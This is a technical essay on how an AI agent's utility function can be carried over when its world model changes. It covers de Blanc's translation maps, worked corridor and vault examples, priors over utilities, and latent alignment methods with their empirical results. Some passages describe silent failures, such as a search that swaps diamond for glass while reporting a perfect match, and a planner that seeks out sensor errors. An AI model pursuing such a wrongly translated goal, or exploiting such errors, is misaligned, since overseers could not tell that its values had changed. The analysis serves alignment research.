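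In a 2011 LessWrong discussion titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter objected that the paper never explains why it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. De Blanc could have defended his order with his own example. In the reverse order, the divergence is infinite if the simulation gives any probability to a cell that cannot come next. Four cells cannot simulate five without some error, so every pair of maps would have an infinite divergence and the search could not rank them.

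### Translating there and back

De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original, whichever model it starts in. This is roughly true for the old cells, which return to themselves with probabilities of 1, 0.851, 0.856 and 1. But the middle cell of the new corridor returns to itself with probability only 0.276, and is more likely to come back as either new cell 2 (0.360) or new cell 4 (0.355). New cells 2 and 4 each return to themselves with probability 0.715.

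A better search could not have made both round trips nearly perfect. Whatever the two matrices are, φ⁻¹φ and φφ⁻¹ have the same diagonal sum, and each diagonal entry is the probability that a cell maps back to itself. The probabilities for the five new cells therefore have the same total as those for the four old cells, which is at most 4. The total for De Blanc's maps is 3.71. Whenever a new model has more states than the old one, some new states must have a return probability below 1.

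His printed matrix for the old cells' round trips also contains an error. It gives a probability of 0.137 that old cell 3 comes back as old cell 1, which would make the probabilities for old cell 3 add up to 1.136. Multiplying his two maps gives 0.001 instead. The mistake affects neither φ nor the new utility function.

### A goal that the sensor doesn't report

The right end is an easy goal to translate because the sensor detects it in both models. The sensor terms alone push φ towards translating new cell 5 as old cell 4. A utility function defined on sensor readings would have sent the agent to the same place without any translation.

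Suppose instead that the goal was to stand in old cell 3, where the sensor reports neither end. The new utility function is then the third row of φ, (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), and the agent goes to new cell 4. Whether this is right depends on why anyone wanted the agent in old cell 3, which was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In a corridor of five cells, those are different places. If the agent was supposed to wait one step from a door at the right end, new cell 4 is correct. If it was supposed to charge its battery at a socket two steps from the left end, it now stops one cell too far to the right. The transitions and sensor readings don't distinguish the two purposes, so running the search for longer would not help.

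Repeated changes of model blur such a goal. If the agent returns to the four-cell model, φ⁻¹ becomes the translation map and the utility function becomes (0, 0.134, 0.856, 0). Old cell 3 is still the best, but old cell 2 no longer has zero utility. Given a choice between old cell 2 for certain and a 10% chance of old cell 3 with an end cell otherwise, the agent would originally have gambled. It now takes old cell 2, because 0.134 is more than a tenth of 0.856.

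### How the search can invert a utility

The sealed vault is a harder test. It holds either a diamond or a piece of glass behind a door that always looks the same. Suppose both models have one state for the diamond and one for the glass, and no action changes the state. Every transition matrix is then the identity matrix. The old utility is 1 for the diamond and 0 for the glass.

If φ and φ⁻¹ both translate diamond as diamond and glass as glass, every prediction is perfect and the cost is zero. But the cost is also zero if both maps swap diamond and glass, because the second swap undoes the first and the readings are the same either way.

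| φ and φ⁻¹ | Cost per action in each direction | New utility of the diamond | New utility of the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both swapped | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both an even mixture | 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The even mixture would make the agent indifferent between diamond and glass. It incurs a penalty of ln 2 for each of the two states, because the simulation gives a probability of one half to a state that is certain to follow. A small change that tilts both maps the same way lowers this penalty, so the search moves away from the mixture towards either the correct maps or the swapped ones. From a random start, the two outcomes are equally likely.

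De Blanc's search returns a definite answer, but it has an even chance of choosing the swapped maps. An agent with those maps prefers glass to diamonds, and its developers would see a perfect score. Bisimulation also loses the utility here, but the developers can see that it has failed.

His requirements conflict in this case. If φ depends only on structure, it has to treat the new diamond and the new glass alike, because swapping their labels changes nothing in either model. The two columns of φ are then equal, as in the even mixture. But the models are isomorphic, so the second requirement calls for an exact pairing. The search finds one, but its random starting values determine which. The same conflict arises in any model where exchanging some of the states changes no transition or reading.

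De Blanc's procedure does better than bisimulation if both models include the action that replaces the diamond with glass through the back wall. That action changes the diamond state but not the glass state, so maps that swap the two labels wrongly predict that a diamond stays a diamond, and their divergence is infinite. The correct maps still have zero divergence and preserve the old utility. This works only if the new model represents a change that no reading ever reveals, so a programmer would probably have to write that change in by hand.

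### Limits and later versions

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says he means it as a start on the subject. He also says the search is intractable for large models. A world with 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million states, so a φ between two models of that size would have about a trillion entries. His matrices cannot represent learned world models with continuous latents.

He leaves several other extensions to his readers. The procedure does not cover an agent that gets new sensors or motors, or one whose new model uses longer or shorter time steps. If developers replaced the tank's float gauge with a camera, for example, A₀ and A₁ would list different readings, and the sensor terms would have no meaning. He also questions his decision to separate uncertainty about which model is correct from uncertainty about which state the world is in. An alternative is a single model in which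 only some states have utilities, with a method for generalizing to the rest.

Another commenter in the 2011 discussion thought that choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for an algorithm was premature. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they model, still treated de Blanc's question as open. It points out that models at different levels of detail do not match perfectly and may seriously contradict each other. Nobody appears to have published a run of the procedure on a large or learned model.

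*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, by the LessWrong author niplav (2024), contains the closest later version. It restates the procedure for Markov decision processes, where the agent sees the state directly. The cost therefore has no sensor terms and instead compares the two models' initial distributions, the probabilities of the states in which the agent might start. If the maps are exact, the average reward from repeating one action in the new model equals the average reward in the old model from a translated initial distribution.

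The initial distributions can break the tie in the vault example, but not always correctly. If both models start with a 90% chance of a diamond, the correct maps still give zero divergence, while the swapped maps match 90:10 with 10:90, which gives a divergence of 0.8 ln 9, or about 1.76 nats, in each direction. But if the old model gives the diamond a 90% chance and the new model gives it only 10%, the swapped maps match the two distributions perfectly, and the correct maps give a divergence of 1.76 nats each way. The agent would learn that the vault probably holds glass and start to prefer glass.

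Alongside this version, niplav proposes a method that assumes the agent already knows how far each old option corresponds to each new one, so it doesn't need to search for a map. This is often realistic, since scientists who replace a theory can usually explain what its terms referred to. Each old preference is between two options and has a strength. Suppose an agent prefers land animals to water animals with strength 2, then learns that half of land animals are mammals and half are insects, and that 90% of water animals are fish. This adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9 to its preference for mammals over fish. The new preferences can form cycles, so the HodgeRank algorithm then finds the utilities whose differences fit them best.

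This method can represent an old concept that was partly or wholly confused, by giving it weights that add up to less than 1. De Blanc's φ cannot, because each of its columns has to add up to 1, so every new state counts as some mixture of old ones. However, somebody has to supply the correspondence. The result can also depend on when the agent runs HodgeRank. In one of niplav's examples, an agent whose ontology changes twice is indifferent between two options if it runs HodgeRank only at the end, but slightly prefers one if it runs HodgeRank after each change.

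Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study translation between a specified model's concepts and those of a person who judges an AI's behaviour. They describe each possible course of events by a list of features, and the person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. The person's feedback depends on which features they believe are present, and they may be mistaken. If a linear map translates the model's features into the person's and is compatible with the person's beliefs about observations, the model can represent any values and feedback that fit those beliefs. Like φ, the map is a matrix, but its entries need not be probabilities. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a foundation model, since researchers already use linear maps to turn language models' internal states into features that people can interpret.

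The values then have to come from the person's feedback, but this also fails in the vault example. If the person sees only the closed door and thinks diamond and glass equally likely, their feedback is the average of the two utilities, so it is the same whether diamond is worth 1 and glass 0 or the reverse. Lang and Forré prove that such ambiguity disappears if every mix of features that can occur is a linear combination of the person's beliefs about the available observations. Opening a few vaults in front of the person would achieve this.

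### Agents that never change their ontology

Designers could try to avoid the problem by writing the agent's utility function and its prior (the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before any evidence) in the same ontology. Such an agent can never abandon that ontology. When its observations stop fitting, it either grows increasingly confused or, if the prior is rich enough, models the observations using the original elements. In both cases the utility function still applies, and the agent needs no φ.

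People may do something similar. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) suspects that people keep their old ontologies and utility functions and add rules of thumb for using new physics in a few circumstances. For example, someone who studies quantum mechanics still wants a warm living room, and still thinks of it as a room full of warm air.

But a utility function can still apply without measuring what its designers intended. De Blanc's agent with the temperature goal knows only classical physics. A rich enough classical prior includes a hypothesis in which the agent's observations come from a giant classical computer that simulates a quantum world. This hypothesis could predict the observations well, but the only atoms in its ontology are the computer's, so the utility function would measure the temperature of the computer's parts and ignore the simulated room. Fixing this requires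 finding the room inside the simulation, which is the translation problem again.

*Ontology identification* makes the same point about AIXI-tl, a version of Hutter's AIXI that considers every program up to a certain length and running time. To make AIXI-tl maximize diamonds instead of reward, its designers would need to find what represents diamonds in whichever programs best predict its observations. There is no general rule for deriving a statement about diamonds or carbon atoms from an arbitrary program that predicts well.

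The agent that de Blanc proposes for practical use resembles one with a fixed prior. He expects it to start with a probability distribution over many ontologies. The programmer would write a utility function for one of them, and the procedure would translate it into all the others before the agent starts running. This agent never abandons its prior or faces a crisis while it runs. But it still needs a φ for every other ontology in the prior, and each φ can go wrong in the ways that the corridor and the vault illustrate. Developers who retrain a learned world model cannot even prepare these translations in advance, because they do not know which ontology the training will produce.

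## Valuing distinctions that the old model did not make

A correct translation map φ settles every score after a re-encoding, because every new state corresponds to exactly one old state, but it doesn't after a refinement. For example, when the tank's single level splits into two chambers, a perfect φ maps every division of sixty litres between them to the same old state. The formula U′ = U∘φ then scores them all at 0. This treats the division between chambers as unimportant, which the old utility neither supports nor contradicts.

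The old score can still limit the new ones. A natural requirement is that the scores of the parts average out to the score of the whole:

U(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) U′(s′), summed over the new states s′ that make up s.

Here P(s′ | s) is the probability that the world is in s′, given that it is in s. The agent makes the same choices as before if its actions can't affect these probabilities.

The average depends on the probabilities, which the old model doesn't contain. Refining a state space adds information, as *Refinement and Coarsening of Bayesian Networks* (2013) points out, so somebody has to judge the relative weights of the new distinctions. Suppose the developers score an uneven tank at −9. To keep the average at 0, they have to score an even tank at 1 if one full tank in ten is uneven, or at 9 if half are.

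### When a state splits

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) treats splitting as part of an agent's own deliberation. In its example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and see two options, dividing it or fighting over it. They then notice several ways to divide it. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so giving each the part they want suits both better than the vague option "divide the orange."

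Their refinement reflection principle says that an option's current score should equal the score the agent expects it to have after reflection:

U₀(A) = E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂],

where u₁ and u₂ are the scores of the two parts and q is the probability of the first. This is looser than the averaging requirement, because it has to hold only in expectation. Suppose an agent scores an option at 5. It thinks reflection is equally likely to give the option's two equally probable parts scores of 8 and 4, or of 6 and 2. The averages would be 6 or 4, but the agent expects 5.

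London and Mohseni prove that when reflection uses no resources, reflecting on the best available option has a positive expected gain if the agent thinks the option's parts may differ in value. In the example, the agent would pick the better part, worth 8 or 6, so it expects 7 instead of 5. When reflection does use resources, and each further refinement has a smaller expected gain than the last, the agent should continue until the expected gain no longer justifies the resources used.

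The theorem doesn't show that the new scores are right. A utility head that filled in random values around the old score would also satisfy the theorem's conditions, and the agent would expect to gain by choosing the options that happened to score highest. London and Mohseni have in mind an agent that specifies more precisely what it is already committed to. A retrained head may have no such commitments, as with the tank agent whose liking for ice came from a random initial weight.

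Some new states are not part of any old state. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) distinguishes refinement, which divides existing possibilities more finely, from expansion, which adds possibilities. If the tank agent discovers a second tank next door, the old scores don't limit how much it should value water there. London and Mohseni can model newly discovered actions as parts of a catch-all option, "anything I haven't thought of", but the agent would need to have scored that option in advance.

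### When states merge

Suppose a collector values a unicorn horn at 100 and a narwhal tusk at 1, then learns that all unicorn horns are narwhal tusks. If dealers sold a tenth of the tusks as horns, a φ with those proportions gives every tusk a value of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9. Hardly any collector would want that value. One who wanted the horn as an antidote to poison has no reason to value it above 1, and one who loved its spiral shape might now value every tusk at 100.

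A new model can also merge states that really differ. Suppose it has a single state for a sealed vault, and 90% of vaults hold a diamond (worth 1) while the rest hold glass (worth 0). Averaging gives that state a score of 0.9, which stays the same after the agent swaps a diamond for glass. No utility function on the new states can score the vault differently before and after the swap, so the developers have to put the distinction back into the model.

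### When a state turns out not to exist

De Blanc's temperature goal is defined by the movement of atoms, so it loses its inputs when the agent adopts a quantum model. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* offers a default rule for such cases: if X turns out to consist of Y, Y takes over X's role in the utility function. Under this rule, someone who values warmth should still value it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles.

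The rule needs a link between X and Y. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, calls cases with a known link the easiest, and gives the molecular theory of heat as an example. He expects the move to quantum physics to require a wider understanding of the new theory, because quantum effects behave so differently.

Temperature shows how a plausible link can fail. In classical physics, it is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the atoms. Suppose the quantum model still lets the agent pick out something like atoms, and the region contains a solid whose atoms all vibrate at one frequency. Quantum theory allows the vibrations to gain or lose energy only in fixed amounts. Let that amount, divided by Boltzmann's constant, be 300 kelvin. When the true temperature is T, the classical formula then returns

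150 K × coth(150 K / T),

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. Even at absolute zero the atoms keep moving, and the formula returns 150 K. An agent that holds this number at 20°C actually keeps the solid at about −8°C. If it had instead carried over temperature as the quantity that determines which way heat flows, it would have kept the solid at 20°C. In the classical model the two definitions always agreed, so the old utility function gave no reason to choose between them.

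Sometimes there is no Y at all. Arbital imagines someone who believes that heat is a fluid called caloric and that this fluid is what makes warmth good. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, they could

- give up on warmth
- value whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity
- go back to their original liking for warmth and attach it to the motion of particles.

Each choice leads to a consistent agent, so consistency gives no reason to prefer one. According to Arbital, the last is most appealing when a value rests on a factual mistake. De Blanc's procedure can only do something like the second, because φ has to map every new state to old ones.

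That could be dangerous. Pärnpuu imagines medieval engineers who believe that witches cause disease and build a machine to eradicate witches. If its utility function counted witches, every state would score the same once the machine learned that there are none, and it would have no reason to prefer one over another. If φ matched witches to the closest thing in the new model, the machine might persecute whoever behaved most like a witch. A utility function that counted cases of disease would not need to change after the discovery.

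### Ten positions become a hundred

U∘φ can go wrong even when the new model only measures more finely. Suppose an agent's world is a line with positions 0 to 9, and its utility is U(x) = x, so it wants to reach the far end. A better sensor then reveals a hundred positions, 0 to 99. The obvious translation, φ(x) = ⌊x/10⌋, drops the last digit. Moving from 39 to 40 then raises the utility by 1, but moving from 40 to 49 doesn't raise it at all. If each step carries a small penalty, the agent stops at 90, nine positions short of the end.

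Signal engineers call such artefacts of coarse measurement aliasing and remove them by smoothing. The corresponding remedy here is to define a prior over utility functions, which assigns each one a plausibility independent of the old scores. The agent then adopts the most plausible function whose average over each old state equals that state's old score.

The smooth candidate x/10 narrowly fails this requirement because its average over positions 40 to 49 is 4.45, while the old score was 4. The average is 0.45 too high for every old position, so the correct line is (x − 4.5)/10.

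| New position | Staircase | x/10 | (x − 4.5)/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.55 |
| 45 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| 49 | 4 | 4.9 | 4.45 |
| Average of 40 to 49 | 4 | 4.45 | 4 |

On the line, the extra 0.45 changes no choices, because it is the same everywhere. It matters if the new model refines only part of the world. Suppose there is a side room with a score of 4.2 in both models. The old agent preferred the room to position 4. An agent using x/10 would prefer a random position from 40 to 49 to the room.

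The averages supply ten equations for a hundred unknown scores, so ninety remain free. A sawtooth that falls within each block of ten and jumps at its end can satisfy them as well as the straight line does. The prior has to choose. If it penalizes bends, by the sum of

(U′(x + 1) − 2U′(x) + U′(x − 1))²,

then (x − 4.5)/10 is the only function with no penalty. A prior that penalizes steep steps instead, by the sum of (U′(x + 1) − U′(x))², flattens the function near both ends. The last step is then worth only a small fraction of a typical one. Even "prefer smooth functions" is therefore not a complete instruction.

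One reply is that the staircase comes from using a deterministic φ, whereas de Blanc's φ is random. A random φ could translate position 47 as old position 4 with probability 0.75 and as old position 5 with probability 0.25, which gives a score of 4.25, the same as on the line.

The reply works in the middle but not at the end that the agent wants to reach. A random φ averages old scores, so it can never return more than 9. If positions 90 to 99 have to average 9, each must score exactly 9, and the agent still stops at 90. Likewise, no φ that preserves the average of a top-scoring old state can make one part of that state better than another. De Blanc's search also mixes old states only where that improves the match between the two models' predictions, not to make utilities smooth.

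### Where the missing values could come from

The example of an AI that manages drugs during surgery shows what different sources of values can do with new distinctions. The AI's old model scores visible pain at −10 and a quiet patient at 0. The new model distinguishes two patterns of brain activity, A and B, but they are equally common and feel equally painful, so the difference shouldn't matter. Pärnpuu uses pain in different brains as an example of different physical states that an agent should recognize as the same thing. The second distinction matters a great deal, because the new model also reveals that one quiet patient in a thousand is awake and in pain, but paralysed by a muscle relaxant.

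| New utility | Pain, pattern A | Pain, pattern B | Quiet, unconscious | Quiet, awake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores both distinctions | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores felt pain | −10 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Scores only pattern A | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The utility that scores felt pain is the right one, but it is the only one that breaks the averaging requirement. Under it, quiet patients average −0.01 instead of 0. The designers gave these patients a score of 0 because they assumed all of them were unconscious. They did not intend it as an average that included hidden suffering. When an old score rests on a mistaken assumption, the averaging requirement carries part of the error into the new utility.

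A smoothness prior gives similar scores to states that the agent's actions easily turn into each other. This is correct when one pattern often turns into the other. But an awake, paralysed patient is one step from unconsciousness, through more anaesthetic, and one step from visible pain, when the muscle relaxant wears off. If the prior penalizes the squared difference in score equally for both steps, the patient's state scores about −5, halfway between the scores of the other two. The score then omits half of the harm because of how the drugs work, regardless of what the patient feels.

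A symmetry prior gives equal scores to states that can be swapped without changing any prediction. If A and B respond alike to every treatment, the prior rules out the utility that scores only pattern A. It doesn't determine which of the other two to use, because awake and unconscious patients respond differently. In the sealed vault, it would wrongly score diamond and glass the same.

A simplicity prior favours utilities that a short program can compute. If the new model has a single latent for felt pain, the program for the right utility is very short. If it has one for crying out instead, the shortest program leaves out the pain of a paralysed patient who cannot cry out. The result depends on which latents training happened to produce, so two models with identical predictions could lead to different values.

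These priors contain no moral knowledge unless someone adds it. The agent's higher-order preferences, meaning its preferences about how to extend its values, could supply some. For example, a person who hates pain may also hold that pain counts equally whatever the brain is doing and that it counts when nobody can see it, which is enough to settle both splits correctly.

On this approach, nobody should impose a general rule for matching models from outside, because the agent has preferences about the translation itself. A patient might not trust the new model's prediction that they will be unconscious, and would not want the AI to act on it. People also have long experience of giving up beliefs while keeping their values. The AI should learn how they would want to handle such changes on reflection, which may differ from how they usually handle them.

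If a general matching rule could handle most cases and report an error in the rest, higher-order preferences would be needed only for the errors. But De Blanc's search can fail without reporting an error. In the vault, it could swap diamond and glass and still report a perfect match.

Artificial agents have a further problem, because they may have no higher-order preferences except those their designers provide. Suppose an agent is cautious with fuel, and prefers ten litres for certain to an even chance of twenty or none. If it then discovers batteries, nothing in its utility for fuel makes it cautious with electric charge as well.

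### Keeping several candidates and asking people

An agent could also keep every plausible extension of its utility function and look for cases where they disagree. Stuart Armstrong calls the underlying problem model splintering in *Generalised models*, a series of posts on the mathematics of changes to a world model. He describes a model by its features, the environments it covers, and the probabilities it assigns. A refined model covers everything the old one did and may add features and environments. A new reward function is a refactoring of the old one if it gives the same score in every environment that has an old counterpart. The reward splinters if several natural refactorings disagree in environments that have no old counterpart.

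For example, a robot earns 1 for each red object it puts in a bin, and in training every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg. A new model adds shape as a feature. Counting red objects, counting cubes, and averaging the two counts are all refactorings of the old reward. They agree while the robot meets only red cubes and blue eggs, so a new feature doesn't always cause splintering. When a red egg arrives, the three rewards give it 1, 0 and 0.5. The robot can then ask a person, or act cautiously by using the lowest score.

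In the hospital example, this method depends on what counts as an old counterpart. If the old state "quiet" covers awake patients, every exact refactoring scores them at 0, and the agent never asks about them. If it covers only the unconscious patients whom the designers had in mind, awake patients are a new case on which the candidate refactorings disagree, and any doctor can say which is right. Armstrong's fuller definition requires only approximate agreement with the old scores, so the agent could still ask about awake patients in either case.

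The agent also has to ask about the harmless split, because a candidate that penalizes only pattern A would have it give patients drugs to shift them from A to B. A retrained model may contain thousands of such distinctions. The agent can ask fewer questions by asking only when the candidates recommend different actions. It could stop asking altogether by rating each state by the lowest score any candidate gives it, but it might then avoid harmless states because one mistaken candidate scores them low.

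The answers can serve as labels for re-fitting the utility, but the people who give them may not understand a distinction that the model has learned, or may judge it wrongly. Pärnpuu gives the example of some past societies that did not count slaves as persons. An agent that asked slaveholders there whether the distinction between slave and free mattered would have received a confident but wrong answer.

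## Aligning old and new latents with shared observations

People need to supply values only for distinctions the old model did not make. The old utility head already scores everything else, so the developers only need to know which old latents the new ones correspond to. They can find this out by running both encoders on the same observations. Each of these observations is an anchor that gives one example of what the translation map φ should return.

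An agent that retrains its own world model has plenty of anchors, because its developers have both encoders and all the old training data. They don't have to label the anchors, since the old utility head can score the anchors' old latents.

### Fitting the map

Let zᵢ be the old latents of anchor i and z′ᵢ its new latents. If training determines the latents up to a rotation or reflection, φ only has to undo one. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimizes

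Σ ‖Qz′ᵢ − zᵢ‖².

1. Encode every anchor with both models, and subtract each model's average latents.
2. Compute the matrix M = Σ zᵢz′ᵢᵀ. Its entry in row j and column k is large if old latent j and new latent k rise and fall together.
3. Find the singular value decomposition M = LSKᵀ, where L and K are orthogonal matrices and S is a diagonal matrix with no negative entries.
4. Set Q = LKᵀ.

A rotation leaves lengths unchanged, so minimizing the squared distances is the same as maximizing the sum of zᵢ · Qz′ᵢ. That sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries of SKᵀQᵀL. The matrix KᵀQᵀL is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and Q = LKᵀ makes them all equal to 1.

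The map is φ(z′) = Q(z′ − m′) + m, where m and m′ are the old and new averages. The new utility is U′(z′) = U(φ(z′)).

For example, suppose a quarter turn sends (x, y) to (−y, x) and both averages are zero. One anchor has old latents (2, 0) and new latents (0, 2). Another has old latents (0, 1) and new latents (−1, 0). Then M has the rows (0, 4) and (−1, 0). In its decomposition, L is the identity matrix, S has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and Kᵀ has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). So Q equals Kᵀ and sends (x′, y′) to (y′, −x′), which undoes the quarter turn exactly. The turn had moved outcomes A and B to (0, 1) and (0.9, 0), and Q moves them back to (1, 0) and (0, −0.9). The old head scores them 1 and 0, so the agent prefers A again.

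If the developers had only the first anchor, the maps (y′, −x′) and (y′, x′) would fit it equally well. A utility that returns the first latent would be the same under either map, but one that returns the second might have its sign reversed. To determine Q completely for n latents, developers need at least n anchors in independent directions, and one more if they estimate the averages from the anchors.

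An affine map, φ(z′) = Az′ + b, can also undo stretching and connect models with different numbers of latents. Developers can fit it by least squares, often with a penalty on large entries in A. It has more parameters than a rotation (40,200 compared with 19,900 for 200 latents), so it needs more anchors.

The map also helps agents that minimize the distance to a goal. If the agent measures the distance from φ(z′) to the old goal vector, a re-encoding that stretches some directions doesn't change which outcome is closer to the goal.

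### Linear heads and the direction of the map

If the head is linear, U(z) = wᵀz, reading it through an affine map gives

wᵀ(Az′ + b) = (Aᵀw)ᵀz′ + wᵀb,

so the new weights are Aᵀw, where A maps new latents to old ones. Least squares gives exactly the same weights if developers skip the map and fit a linear head directly to the old head's scores on the anchors. For a linear head, alignment is therefore re-fitting with the old scores as labels. With a curved utility such as −(level − 60)², the two methods differ. The map only has to recover the level, and the old head supplies the curve, even at levels that no anchor contains.

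A steering vector is a displacement of the latents, so it is converted by the forward map from old latents to new ones. For a rotation, this rule and the rule for utility weights give the same vector. They differ if a re-encoding triples the first latent. Suppose the old weights are (1, 1), and outcomes C and D have old latents (1, 0) and (0, 2), so D wins by 2 to 1. The new latents are (3, 0) and (0, 2). The correct new weights, (1/3, 1), preserve the scores. Converting the weights like a steering vector instead gives (3, 1), and C wins by 9 to 2.

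### What anchors add to behavioural matching

Bisimulation and de Blanc's search compare states by what they lead to, so neither can identify the diamond in the sealed vault. Anchors can match states by what the agent has already observed. Suppose a recording shows somebody putting a diamond in the vault and shutting the door. If both models still represent the diamond after the door shuts, their latents at the end of the recording pair the old diamond state with the new one. The anchors have to be whole recordings instead of single frames, both in this case and for any model with a running memory, such as Dreamer 3.

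But training a model to predict observations does little to make it keep representing something that no later observation will reveal. If the new latents no longer distinguish diamond from glass, no anchor can restore that distinction.

### Combining parts of separately trained agents

In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of alignment on agents that play simple games from images. Their method, Semantic Alignment for Policy Stitching (SAPS), splits each trained agent into an encoder, which turns four consecutive frames into latents, and a controller, which turns the latents into an action. It then connects one agent's encoder to another agent's controller through an affine map computed by singular value decomposition, without further training of either part.

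Many of these agents had trained on games that looked different, so Ricciardi and colleagues had to make pairs of matching frames. They made some pairs by recolouring recorded frames and others by replaying the same actions in both versions of the game, which works only if any randomness comes from a seed that both versions share. They acknowledge that matching frames would be harder to collect in a highly random environment. Developers who retrain a single agent avoid this problem because they can give the same frame to the old and new encoders.

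In CarRacing, the agent drives around a track seen from above. The versions differ in grass colour, camera distance and task, such as driving slowly or using reordered controls. Ricciardi and colleagues trained agents with five random seeds, tested each combination on ten tracks and averaged the scores. The test most like retraining a model on the same data used two agents trained on green grass with the standard task but different seeds. The combination averaged 175 without alignment and 822 with it, close to the 829 achieved by an agent trained as a whole.

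The results were much worse in LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft on a platform. At normal gravity, unaligned combinations scored between −444 and −390. Alignment raised these scores to between 8 and 52, but agents trained as a whole scored about 190 to 220. With controllers trained for weak gravity, even aligned combinations scored −242 and −204.

Yet the latents seemed to match well. In both games, alignment raised the average cosine similarity between matched frames from 0.23–0.30 to 0.92–0.99. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that landing is delicate enough for a slight mismatch to cause a crash, and report that a few very poor combinations pulled down the average performance. Even at a similarity of 0.99, two vectors of equal length are 8° apart and differ by 14% of their length, and at 0.92 they differ by 40%.

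### Describing latents by their similarity to anchors

Ricciardi and colleagues had earlier developed R3L, which uses anchors without fitting a map. It replaces each latent vector z with its relative representation, a list of its cosine similarities to the encoded anchors a₁, …, aₙ:

r(z) = (cos(z, a₁), …, cos(z, aₙ)).

Rotating all the latents about the origin also rotates the anchors, so the angles between latents and anchors stay the same. With the two anchors from the quarter-turn example, outcome A has the relative representation (1, 0) both before and after the turn. A controller trained on relative representations should therefore work with any encoder that preserves these angles.

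This table compares the average CarRacing scores of R3L and SAPS. The last column shows the scores of agents trained as a whole on each version.

| Encoder | Controller | No alignment | R3L | SAPS | Trained as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green grass | Standard task | 175 | 781 | 822 | 829 |
| Green grass | Slow driving | 148 | 268 | 764 | 996 |
| Distant camera | Standard task | 152 | 527 | 714 | 872 |

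On the standard task, R3L did nearly as well as SAPS with green grass and the usual camera, but clearly worse with the distant camera. It did worst on slow driving, where its agents had already done poorly before they were combined (624). SAPS also did worse on slow driving, with scores that varied widely between seeds.

R3L has two drawbacks for carrying a utility function over to a new world model. Its controllers have to train on relative representations from the start, so it cannot be used with a head that already takes ordinary latents as input. The encoder also keeps changing the anchors' latents during that training, and Ricciardi and colleagues had to smooth them with a moving average. They could not get R3L agents to train on LunarLander at all.

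Cosine similarity also discards the length of a vector. In the tank example, (40, 0) and (60, 0) point in the same direction, so they have the same similarity to every anchor. A utility head that takes only these similarities as input would assign the same utility to a tank with 40 litres as to one with 60.

### A policy is not a utility

These experiments transferred a policy between encoders, not a utility function. A driving policy can recover from small errors because, if the car drifts left, the controller can see the drift in the next frames and steer back. Errors in a utility function aren't corrected this way. If the map makes a propped-up float look like a full tank, the agent will conclude that it has reached its goal. A planner may even seek out such errors. A utility function also has to preserve how much better one outcome is than another for the agent to choose correctly between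 gambles, whereas good driving requires only the right action at each moment.

LunarLander may be misleading in the opposite direction, because small errors at each step can make a controller crash, while a head that is slightly wrong about each landing might still rank a soft landing above a crash. The scores therefore show that a fitted map can make latents usable by another network, but they don't measure how well it would preserve a ranking of outcomes.

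### Moving probes and steering vectors between language models

Linear probes are closer to a utility head because they return a score. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment between language models from three families (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B). They fitted affine maps on 12,800 neutral texts, half of them complete Wikipedia sentences and half the beginnings of the same sentences. They did not fit the maps on any of the texts they used to test the probes.

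In all twelve combinations of models and concepts, the moved probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. For a ranking, this is a larger loss than those percentages suggest. The models' own probes had an AUC of 0.96–0.98, so they ranked about 97% of pairs of a positive and a negative example correctly. A moved probe that keeps 85% of the margin above chance ranks about 90% correctly, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rises from about 3% to about 10%.

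As a control, Sadeghi and Becker moved the probes using the rule for steering vectors. Probes moved into Gemma this way kept between −10% and 17% of their performance above chance, compared with 86–91% under the correct rule. A rotation did about as well as the affine map in ten of the twelve cases, but did clearly worse when they moved sentiment probes into Gemma.

Steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. In eleven of the twelve cases, this was a smaller share than the probes kept. When Sadeghi and Becker used a measure of probe performance that does not level off near a perfect score, the probes kept only 65–79%, and they kept more than the steering vectors in only nine cases. The twelve cases involve only three models, so they are not independent evidence.

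Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used words as anchors instead of observations. For each word, they computed the direction in a model's latents that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words, then used it to move the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other. They measured how similarly each moved direction and the receiving model's own direction for that word changed the probabilities of about 2,500 other words. Across 56 pairings of models from different families, the rotation achieved 92% of the best linear map's correlation.

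They also moved such vectors from language models trained only on text into a model that answers questions about pictures. Adding the difference between two words' vectors, such as "elephant" minus "dog", made the model name the new object in 91% of tests, compared with 99% when the vectors came from the model itself.

The results were weaker between language models and image classifiers that had never trained on text. The rotated vectors had 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. The best linear map reached 23–27%, so letting the map stretch as well as rotate would have recovered little of the loss.

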